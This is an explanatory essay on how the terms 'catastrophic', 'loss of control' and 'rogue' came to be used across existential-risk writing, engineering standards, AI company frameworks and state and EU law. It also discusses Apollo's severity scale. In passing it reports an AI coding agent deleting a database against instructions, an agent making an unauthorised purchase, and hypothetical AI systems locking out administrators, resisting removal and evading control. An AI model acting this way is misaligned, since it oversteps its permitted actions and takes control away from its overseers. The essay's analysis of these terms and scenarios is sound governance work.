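# How "catastrophic", "loss of control" and "rogue" moved from debate about existential risk into business and standards documents

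## What the three words meant before they were shared

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have used "loss of control" for both the deletion of a company's database and the extinction of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that a coding assistant that wiped a production database against explicit instructions would fit the European Union's definition of the phrase. In the same report, they reserve their own category of "strict" loss of control for events as severe and permanent as human extinction.

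"Catastrophic" and "rogue" have similarly wide ranges of meaning. A catastrophic outcome may be the collapse of civilisation or the failure of one agency's computer system. A rogue system may be a machine that turns against humanity or a wireless router installed without the IT department's approval. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, adopted all three terms to describe threats to humanity. Engineers and security specialists were already using them, mostly for events affecting a single aircraft, agency or network.

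### Catastrophe on the scale of humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper that later writers still start from. It sorts risks into six categories by scope (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

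Whether a risk is endurable or terminal depends much more on whether humanity can recover than on how many people die. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, and he did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as terminal, on similar grounds. An outcome with billions of survivors can still be terminal if it permanently closes off humanity's future. His list includes "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far cleverer than people whose makers have given it the wrong goal. His example is a system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

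Usage was never quite uniform, even among specialists. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports the impression that most of the literature uses the term to mean only extinction and leaves out lost potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys a range of candidate definitions, which differ, for instance, on whether the thing lost is potential or expected value.

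"Global catastrophic risk" is the wider class. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledged that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and used it loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They wrote that an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but that an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped it entirely. They deliberately left the thousandfold range between these examples vague. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more". The figures are correct, but his wording reads as a cut-off, which Bostrom and Cirkovic had declined to set.

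By Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure, the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars were global catastrophes, and humanity survived them all. Existential risks are the subset of global catastrophic risks from which humanity could not recover. Societies have mostly learned to manage hazards by living through them, and Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that this method is useless against a disaster that can happen only once.

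### Catastrophe on the scale of an organisation

In February 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually called FIPS 199, which sets out a scale for rating federal agencies' information and computer systems. An agency rates the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they should not), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (people who need it cannot get it) as low, moderate or high. The impact is high if the agency could expect the loss to have a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" on its operations, its assets or individuals. NIST's examples are an agency being unable to perform one or more of its primary functions, major damage to assets, major financial loss, and death or life-threatening injury.

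NIST did not tie the levels to sums of money. Each agency applies the scale in its own context and considers the national interest, so a loss that a large department would absorb could rate as high for a small one. "Severe" and "catastrophic" share a single level, so a later reader cannot tell from a "high" rating which of the two the agency had in mind. For a whole system, the agency uses the highest rating of anything the system holds. In one of NIST's worked examples, a power plant's control system serves a large military installation. Its administrative records rate low throughout, but corrupted or missing sensor data would have a high impact, so the whole system rates high for integrity and availability.

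The US Department of Defense does use figures. *MIL-STD-882E*, the 2012 edition of its system safety standard, classes a mishap as catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of 10 million dollars or more. Bostrom and Cirkovic were sure they had a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses, a sum a million times larger than the department's. "Catastrophic" was already the top hazard category in the standard's 1984 edition, so the department did not borrow the word from them.

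In this setting, engineers use "catastrophic" to decide how much work a hazard demands, without making any claim about civilisation. They combine the severity of a possible mishap with its probability to get a risk level. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to occur often is a high risk, while one with a chance below about one in a million is usually a medium risk. Nobody can estimate software's failure rate from past data, so for software they combine severity with the program's degree of autonomy. If a program controls dangerous hardware, a fault could be catastrophic, and nobody would have time to detect it and step in, the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and then run in-depth safety tests.

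### Older losses of control, and older rogues

US government policy includes "loss of control" in its definition of a data breach. In *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017), the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, defined a breach as the "loss of control, compromise, unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized acquisition, or any similar occurrence" in which someone gets, or may get, access to personal information without authority or for an unauthorised purpose. The document's everyday examples include a stolen laptop, an email to the wrong person, a box of documents lost in shipping, and a stranger overhearing officials discuss a job applicant. According to NIST's online glossary, the same wording appears in a main federal catalogue of security safeguards and in a glossary for national security systems.

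Here the agency loses custody of information, and no machine has to disobey anyone. Deleting a database would not be a breach in this sense if it exposed no personal data, though it could still have a high impact under FIPS 199 as a loss of integrity. So two documents that the same federal security officer may use already classify the same event differently, even when no AI is involved.

In aviation, "loss of control" is closer to its everyday meaning: the aircraft departs from the flight path its pilot intended. CICTT, the international team that maintains the standard categories for aviation accidents, has a category called "Loss of Control–Inflight". In October 2011 it extended the category to unmanned aircraft that stray dangerously after losing their data link, except when a component failure directly caused the loss of the link. Investigators file those events only under component failure,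 so two drones could fly the same wrong path and be placed in different categories.

Stix and colleagues searched the documents of other safety-critical industries for a definition of "loss of control" that would carry over to AI, but did not find one. For car-safety regulators, the phrase can mean a skid that takes a car off the driver's intended path. In nuclear safety, it can mean either a runaway chain reaction, such as Chernobyl, or a licence holder mislaying a radioactive source. In defence, it ranges from lost information to an enemy's seizure of a nuclear weapon. Engineers have used the phrase for both small and terrible events, and have relied on context to tell them apart.

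"Rogue" has its own technical meaning in network engineering, where a rogue access point is a wireless access point that someone has connected to an organisation's network without permission. An attacker may have planted it to capture traffic, but just as often an employee installed it to get a better signal at their desk. The term covers both cases because it refers to the lack of authorisation, whatever the motive. It does not imply that the device has aims of its own, whereas in much of the writing on rogue AI the worry is the machine's own aims.

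### Broadening, or two vocabularies meeting

Linguists call it semantic broadening when a word comes to cover more cases than it used to. "Bird", for example, once meant a young bird and now means any bird. When words for harm broaden, the added cases are often milder. If this is what happened to "catastrophic", the word first had a severe meaning, about humanity, and progressively weaker meanings were later derived from it.

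The dates do not fit that account well. The military was classifying hazards as "catastrophic" some eighteen years before Bostrom's paper, and NIST's scale came four years before the book on global catastrophic risks. "Loss of control" looks even less like a phrase that engineers took from AI safety. Most of the 130 works on AI's future that Stix and colleagues reviewed never mention it. The reviewers suspect this is because the phrase is relatively new as a name for the threat from AI, but the nuclear documents they cite for it go back to 1991.

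The starting point is better described as a meeting of two established vocabularies than as the dilution of one. Each group can keep using a word as it always has. An auditor who rates the failure of a payroll system as catastrophic today means what NIST meant in 2004. The difficulty starts when both groups read the same document, because each can take the word in its own sense without noticing that there is another. Dilution would call for defending the old meaning, but here both meanings are legitimate, and it is usually enough to state the scale by saying for whom the outcome would be catastrophic.

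Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, deliberately brought the vocabularies together. They review how AI safety researchers, scholars of existential risk and safety engineers each understand loss of control, then build on an engineering method called STAMP. In STAMP, an analyst models any operation, including the people in it, as a structure of controllers and controlled processes. The operation is safe while it stays within set limits and control is lost when it leaves them, so an accident is a loss of control more or less by definition. The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, which Barrett and colleagues allow to range from human extinction to any other harm someone wants to avoid.

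This provides a useful common vocabulary for small and vast events, but the same safeguards will not necessarily work for both. Barrett and colleagues note that their framework does not address alignment (whether an AI system pursues what people intend), and they leave open whether it could be applied to systems that match or surpass human intelligence.

The older engineering usage also does not rule out later broadening. A company or a legislator can take the severe sense from AI safety and then stretch it to cover lesser events. To distinguish this from a merging of the two fields' usages, one needs to know who wrote a definition, when, and which field they drew it from.

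### Comparing the definitions

Definitions from such different fields can be compared by asking who suffers the harm, how much harm the word requires, whether anyone can reverse it, and what caused it. The first three questions are close to what Bostrom meant by scope and intensity. Cause needs a separate question because Bostrom's definition applies whatever the cause, while the definition of a rogue device depends almost entirely on it.

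| Definition | Who suffers the harm | How much harm | Reversible? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, Bostrom | Humankind and its successors | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No, by definition | Any |
| Global catastrophic risk, Bostrom and Cirkovic | A large part of humanity | Clearly met at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars | Sometimes | Any |
| "High" impact, NIST | An organisation or individuals | Loss of a primary function, major loss, or death | Not part of the test | A breach of security |
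| "Catastrophic" mishap, Department of Defense | People, property or the environment | One death, or 10 million dollars | Must be permanent for disability and environmental damage, not for money | An unintended event |
| "Breach", OMB | Mainly the people whose data it is | No minimum | Not part of the test | Theft, error or misuse |

They differ most on the third question. Under FIPS 199 the duration of an outage counts, but an agency can recover completely and still have suffered a high impact. OMB goes further, requiring an employee who loses a phone containing personal data to report it even if they expect to find it, partly because the agency may be able to wipe it remotely. In this usage control is lost while everyone still hopes to regain it, and the main purpose of declaring the loss is to make recovery more likely. By contrast, a terminal outcome in Bostrom's sense may leave survivors,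 but they can never recover what was lost.

Comparing dated definitions can show that a meaning appeared, changed or moved from one field to another, but not how common it is. A definition in a federal standard may govern thousands of audits or go unread, and one vendor's loose use of "rogue" is no evidence about the rest of the industry. Measuring prevalence would require collecting documents from several fields and years and sorting every use of each word by its meaning, which none of the works named here does. The review by Stix and colleagues comes nearest, but it counts scenarios rather than uses of a word. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, a share they warn may be inflated because extinction is unusually easy to price.

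## "Catastrophic": how much harm the word requires

AI companies began attaching figures to "catastrophic" in 2023, when they first published rules for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The term covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic added in a footnote that the worst catastrophes could go well beyond these figures. It excluded harm that spreads through wider social processes to which AI contributes indirectly, which it considered important but outside the document's scope.

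OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition expressly included existential risk. It did not specify how many people counted as "many", so only the economic criterion had a numerical threshold.

Both thresholds are lower than the one in the literature on global catastrophic risk. An event that kills "thousands" may be smaller than the earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic ruled out as a global catastrophe, and the companies' monetary figure falls inside the range those two left vague. So if the AI safety sense of "catastrophic" has broadened, it did so partly in the developers' own safety policies, before any legislature took up the word.

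### Two companies, two directions

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The new term is milder, but the threshold is at least as high as before, because the economic figure stayed the same and "many" people became "thousands". The definition no longer mentions existential risk, although an existential catastrophe would meet it.

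The size of the harm is only one of five criteria that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible in the same form without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that people could later repair can therefore meet the last criterion if it is immediate. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion, and said that a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest could be a weapon for controlling nation states. In 2025 it decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria and moved it to other policies.

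Anthropic, by contrast, raised the level of harm the word requires. The general definition in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no figures. It covers the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy does indicate a scale in one entry, on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic means events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and handles legal thresholds in separate documents. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

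Developers that sell mainly to other businesses have reason to focus on different harms. Cohere, a Canadian company of this kind, built its 2025 safety framework around harms that could arise when its customers use its models, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, and it judges their likelihood and severity in that setting. This suits a bank choosing a model for its call centre. It also means that a severe risk in Cohere's terms and a "severe harm" in OpenAI's may differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

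### From company policy into law

These company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The two state laws adopted the developers' concern with extreme harm but set a much lower threshold for it.

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not say how many casualties were "mass". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September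 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for a second bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists Anthropic among the second bill's supporters.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, which made "catastrophic risk" a legal term in California. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

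- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the risks the law covers with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. So the threshold is low by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, but it still excludes most of the harm AI does in ordinary use.

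The casualty figure fell as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, set it at more than 100 people. In most other respects, lawmakers weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and specified that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

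Summaries of the law tend to leave out serious injuries, which also count towards its threshold. The Assembly committee's synopsis refers to risks that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, likewise gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of what it covers. But a chemical attack that killed three people and seriously injured 60 would also meet the statutory test.

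New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm", which it defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of the same four types, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

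Federal guidance had already used the word in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present. The framework does not specify how large a risk must be to count as catastrophic, so each organisation has to judge for itself, as with NIST's 2004 security categories.

### One company, two thresholds

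Leading developers now keep two definitions. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. In its June 2026 proposals for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, although its own policy requires far more harm. The two definitions can differ because Anthropic uses its own policy to choose which dangers to work on first, while a statute has to establish who has which duties.

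OpenAI's arrangement is more confusing because two of its documents use the phrase "severe harm" with different thresholds. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May as a companion to the Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, while in the newer document it includes a single incident with just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI does warn that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

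The gap matters less in practice than it might seem, because OpenAI tests what models can do rather than how many deaths or how much financial loss they cause. Both documents define the top level for cybersecurity in nearly the same words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach that level under the Preparedness Framework, based on its abilities rather than on how much damage it had done.

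These definitions may soon change again. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The thresholds side by side

| Document and term | Deaths or injuries | Money | Required cause | Must the harm be irreversible? |
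|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, "catastrophic risk" | "Many individuals" severely harmed or killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Increasingly powerful AI models | No |
| OpenAI, 2025, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | For tracked risks, a new danger from frontier AI | No, if people feel the harm at once |
| OpenAI, 2026, "severe harm" in its legal framework | Includes more than 50 deaths | Includes $1 billion | Material contribution by a frontier model to a single incident | No |
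| Anthropic, 2023, "catastrophic risk" | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | An AI model, directly | No |
| Anthropic, 2026, "catastrophic risk" | No general figure; COVID-19 scale for new weapons | No figure | Advanced AI | No, though existential threats are an example |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024, "critical harm" | "Mass casualties" | $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited oversight, or comparable harms | No |
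| California Legislature, SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident of the listed kinds | No |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Weapons, or crimes with no meaningful human intervention | No |
| NIST, 2023, "catastrophic risks" | No figure | No figure | An AI system | No |

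These documents differ most from Bostrom's definition of existential risk in the last column, since none of them makes irreversibility a general requirement. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closest, with a separate entry for AI systems whose sabotage could "irreversibly and substantially" raise the chance of a global catastrophe. Even in that entry, "irreversibly" describes the increase in risk, and the catastrophe itself may never happen.

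### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI agent mistakenly deletes a retailer's order records, and the company loses $20 million. The US Department of Defense would class a mishap with a loss of that size as catastrophic, because its threshold is $10 million. The loss would fall far below the threshold in every AI definition that sets a figure. It is a fiftieth of California's threshold and a far smaller fraction of OpenAI's original one. NIST's guidance gives no figure, so a small retailer facing bankruptcy could fairly call the loss catastrophic, while a large one could treat it as a bad quarter.

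In the next case, a cyberattack costs a shipping company $1.2 billion and nobody is hurt. The total exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but whether the attack meets the state's definition also depends on how it was carried out and which losses count. It fits the cyberattack category if a model planned and carried it out alone, but not if a criminal used the model as an assistant and directed each step, because the category requires that no human meaningfully oversaw the model. The law counts intangible as well as tangible property, so destroyed data probably qualifies, but it is less clear that lost sales do. If $300 million of the total were lost sales and a court excluded them, the remaining $900 million would fall short.

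The criminal's role would have mattered less under SB 1047, because it was enough for a model to provide precise instructions. However, the bill required the attack to be on critical infrastructure. The loss is less than a hundredth of the financial threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it would not count as severe under any version of the facts.

A pandemic that kills 10 million people is large enough for every definition in the table, and Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly count it as a global catastrophe. It is probably not an existential one, because humanity has recovered from worse. If the virus evolved naturally, none of the AI definitions applies. If a terrorist group made it with expert-level help from a model, California's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions all apply. Anthropic's 2023 wording is a slightly awkward fit, because it required a model to cause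 the damage directly, and here a person would have released the virus. But the same document lists deliberate misuse as a main source of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic evidently meant to include such an attack.

California's definition therefore covers this pandemic and, if the model acted alone, the attack on the shipping company, but it doesn't cover the retailer's case.

### Why a statute needs a number

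Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Any of these provisions can lead to a lawsuit in which a judge must decide whether a risk was catastrophic.

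Anthropic's 2026 wording would work badly as a legal definition. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether the failure of one large country's payment system amounts to "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A company accused of misleading the public could argue that its statement did not concern a catastrophic risk, and an employee deciding whether to speak up could not tell whether the law would protect them. With a threshold of 50 people, the dispute would at least be about evidence of what might happen and how many people it might affect. NIST can do without a figure because its guidance is voluntary and nobody is penalized for interpreting the word differently.

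This argument supports having a number, but it does not show that the number should be as low as 50. A developer could in principle assess the risk of an event that kills 10 million people in advance. A low figure is more useful after an incident, when the state has to decide whether it was serious enough to report, because a threshold set at global catastrophe would almost never apply until it was too late to learn from the result. The exact figure also looks more like a legislative choice than a finding about AI. California settled on more than 50 after considering more than 100, and New York's legislators chose 100.

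Even with a numerical threshold, judges will have to interpret "foreseeable", "material", "meaningful" and "single incident". If one malicious program spreads to 40 companies and costs each of them $30 million, the total is $1.2 billion, but the companies' lawyers and the developer's lawyers may disagree about whether that was one incident or 40.

### Whether a low threshold also covers the worst outcomes

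California's definition can be criticized for putting a large industrial accident and human extinction in the same class. In 2025, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its higher threshold, saying that it wanted the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Defenders of the lower threshold can reply that anything that kills 10 million people also kills more than 50, so a developer that must assess the smaller risk must also assess the larger one.

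The reply is correct about size, but it fails for some outcomes because the definition also restricts the cause. Suppose a model helps a laboratory with legitimate vaccine research, and a virus the laboratory has modified escapes and causes a pandemic. The model did not help to make a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control, so the pandemic seems to fall outside the definition however many people die. The definition also excludes a lawful military operation by the federal government, whatever the death toll, and a slow, permanent loss of human influence over the future. Such a loss would be existential in Bostrom's sense but need not involve a single incident, a death or any damage to property.

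Legislators may have had good reasons for these limits. A state has little power over federal military operations, and a developer could hardly be responsible for every social change its products contribute to. Still, the limits mean that the definition covers only some kinds of event between 50 deaths and extinction, and leaves out others that could be just as bad.

Where the reply holds, it shows only that developers must consider the worst risks, not that they must treat them differently from lesser ones. SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer could put extinction in its own tier, with stricter safeguards, but the law does not require this. Separate treatment matters because a company can insure against a billion-dollar cyberattack and rebuild its systems afterwards, but neither measure would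 help with an outcome from which nobody recovers.

Legislators could meet most of the objection by keeping the low threshold and adding a second, higher class for harm that is global or irreversible. That higher class now exists mainly in the companies' own policies, which they can rewrite. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. California requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework it maintains under SB 53. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law, and Anthropic has its compliance framework. The duty does not clearly extend to the separate policies in which the two companies set their higher thresholds.

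## "Loss of control": from no way back to any departure from instructions

A harm can be "catastrophic" under the laws and company policies on AI even if people later recover from it. Definitions of "loss of control" differ mainly over recovery. The strictest require that people have little or no prospect of regaining control of an AI system, while the loosest require only that the system disobey one instruction.

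### The words that make a definition wide or narrow

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Its first edition, published in January 2025, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

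Stix and colleagues had asked whether the old wording covered cases where recovery is very hard but possible. The new wording does cover them. It also tests how hard recovery would be, rather than whether people know of a way to do it. Under the old wording, engineers who could see no way to stop a system had arguably lost control of it, even if one of them found an easy method the next morning.

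Both versions are narrow because the system must be outside "anyone's" control, which excludes a stolen copy of a model that the thief still controls. "Extremely costly" is less clear, because the experts give no figure and do not specify who bears the cost. A small company might find it extremely costly to rebuild its records after an AI agent's mistake. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this would not count, by separating loss of control from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems, but someone who reads only the one-sentence definition would not know this.

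The European Union's definition is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't consider whether people could regain control. "Reliably" makes it much broader, since a model that follows instructions 99 times out of 100 is arguably not one that people can reliably direct. "Or" is ambiguous. It could mean that losing any one of these abilities is enough, or that people must lose all three, just as someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk can usually do neither.

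In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which has a wider definition still. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from its operators' rules;
- alters its operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
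- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies harm to humanity in the other six, but the drafters gave each item its own lettered paragraph, which suggests each applies on its own. If so, an airline's chatbot that helps a customer with a recipe meets the definition by operating beyond its intended scope.

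The senators' bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems and advise Congress on existential threats, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not take part. Testers would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss-of-control scenarios. Because the definition is so wide, they would find that every model was almost certain to cause one, which would not help Congress tell dangerous models from ordinary ones. They could avoid this by reporting the seven items separately, because a finding that a model subverts shutdown mechanisms is informative in itself.

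The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, combines the two approaches. Its *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control defines the term as a model departing from its authorised constraints so far that its operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired outcomes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, applies the term more broadly, counting a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as "technically" a case of it.

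### Whether a deleted database counts

As Stix and colleagues argue, the database deletion fits the Code's wording because the coding agent acted against instructions to change nothing, so its users could not reliably direct it. This depends on the looser reading of the Code's "or", because the users could still shut the agent down. The deletion doesn't fit the first Safety Report's wording, because the users easily regained control of the agent. It doesn't fit the 2026 edition's either, because regaining control was not extremely costly.

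Stix and colleagues set out the argument for a broad reading of the Code but reject it. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such small events, partly because the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk". A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one company's lost database meets neither condition. The Code's text supports them. Under one of its recitals, readers should resolve doubts about the listed risks by considering how probable and severe the harm is, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code also treats being hard or impossible to reverse as a contributing characteristic of a systemic risk, not an essential one. The most plausible reading is therefore that a loss of control must be large but need not be permanent.

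However, the requirement of scale comes from other parts of the Code. If a vendor or consultant copies only the sentence that defines loss of control, the definition no longer requires scale and easily covers the deleted database.

### Apollo's review and its three degrees

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition, so they turned to published scenarios. They searched 130 works for passages that told a detailed story of how an outcome came about or gave a detailed causal argument for it. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions: the European one, the first Safety Report's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, and that of the Singapore Consensus, a statement by researchers on priorities for AI safety. Of these, 12 were concrete enough for someone to estimate the economic damage. Stix and colleagues matched half of the 12 to existing estimates and made rough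 calculations for the rest.

Besides the four that end in human extinction, two of the 12 end in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. From this set they derived three degrees of severity:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily and cheaply. The deleted database belongs here, as does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without permission after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
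- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, although the AI resists removal.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, with extinction as the main example.

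Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not properly apply to Deviations and use the phrase only for the other two degrees.

The review is good evidence that people who write about AI's future mean large events by "loss of control". Its filter for definitions was loose enough to include the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so it could have admitted small events too, but none appeared. However, the reviewers had chosen works about the implications of future AI progress and about capabilities that might undermine control, where there is little reason to describe a lost database. A similar review of corporate incident reports might find almost only Deviations. The result therefore shows how one community uses the phrase, which is weaker evidence that other uses are mistaken.

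The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats that would count as national-level events. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues chose it because it was the highest economic threshold in the assessment. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. If an AI system wrecked $500 million worth of power equipment, the US government could therefore count the damage as a national-level event, while it would be a Deviation in Apollo's scheme.

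### How the severity score works

To place the 12 scenarios on a graph, Stix and colleagues converted each estimate of economic damage into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so log10 of one million is 6. The top of the scale, where the extinction scenarios are placed, is set at $550 trillion (5.5 × 10^14) in damage, which has a logarithm of about 14.74. A loss of $1 million therefore scores 100 × 6 / 14.74, or about 41. The national threshold of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of about 9.15 and scores about 62.

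| Damage | Score | Share of the damage at the top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 | One part in 550 million |
| $1.4 billion, the national threshold | 62 | One part in about 390,000 |
| $30 billion, the least costly of the 12 scenarios | 71 | One part in about 18,000 |
| $55 trillion | 93 | One tenth |
| $275 trillion | 98 | One half |
| $550 trillion, extinction | 100 | All |

Each tenfold increase in damage adds just under seven points, whether from $1 million to $10 million or from $55 trillion to $550 trillion. A million-dollar accident therefore scores about two-fifths as much as the end of humanity, which can mislead readers who assume the scores are proportional to harm. The lower scores also depend on the arbitrary choice of $1 as zero. If the scale started at $1,000 instead, the same accident would score 26.

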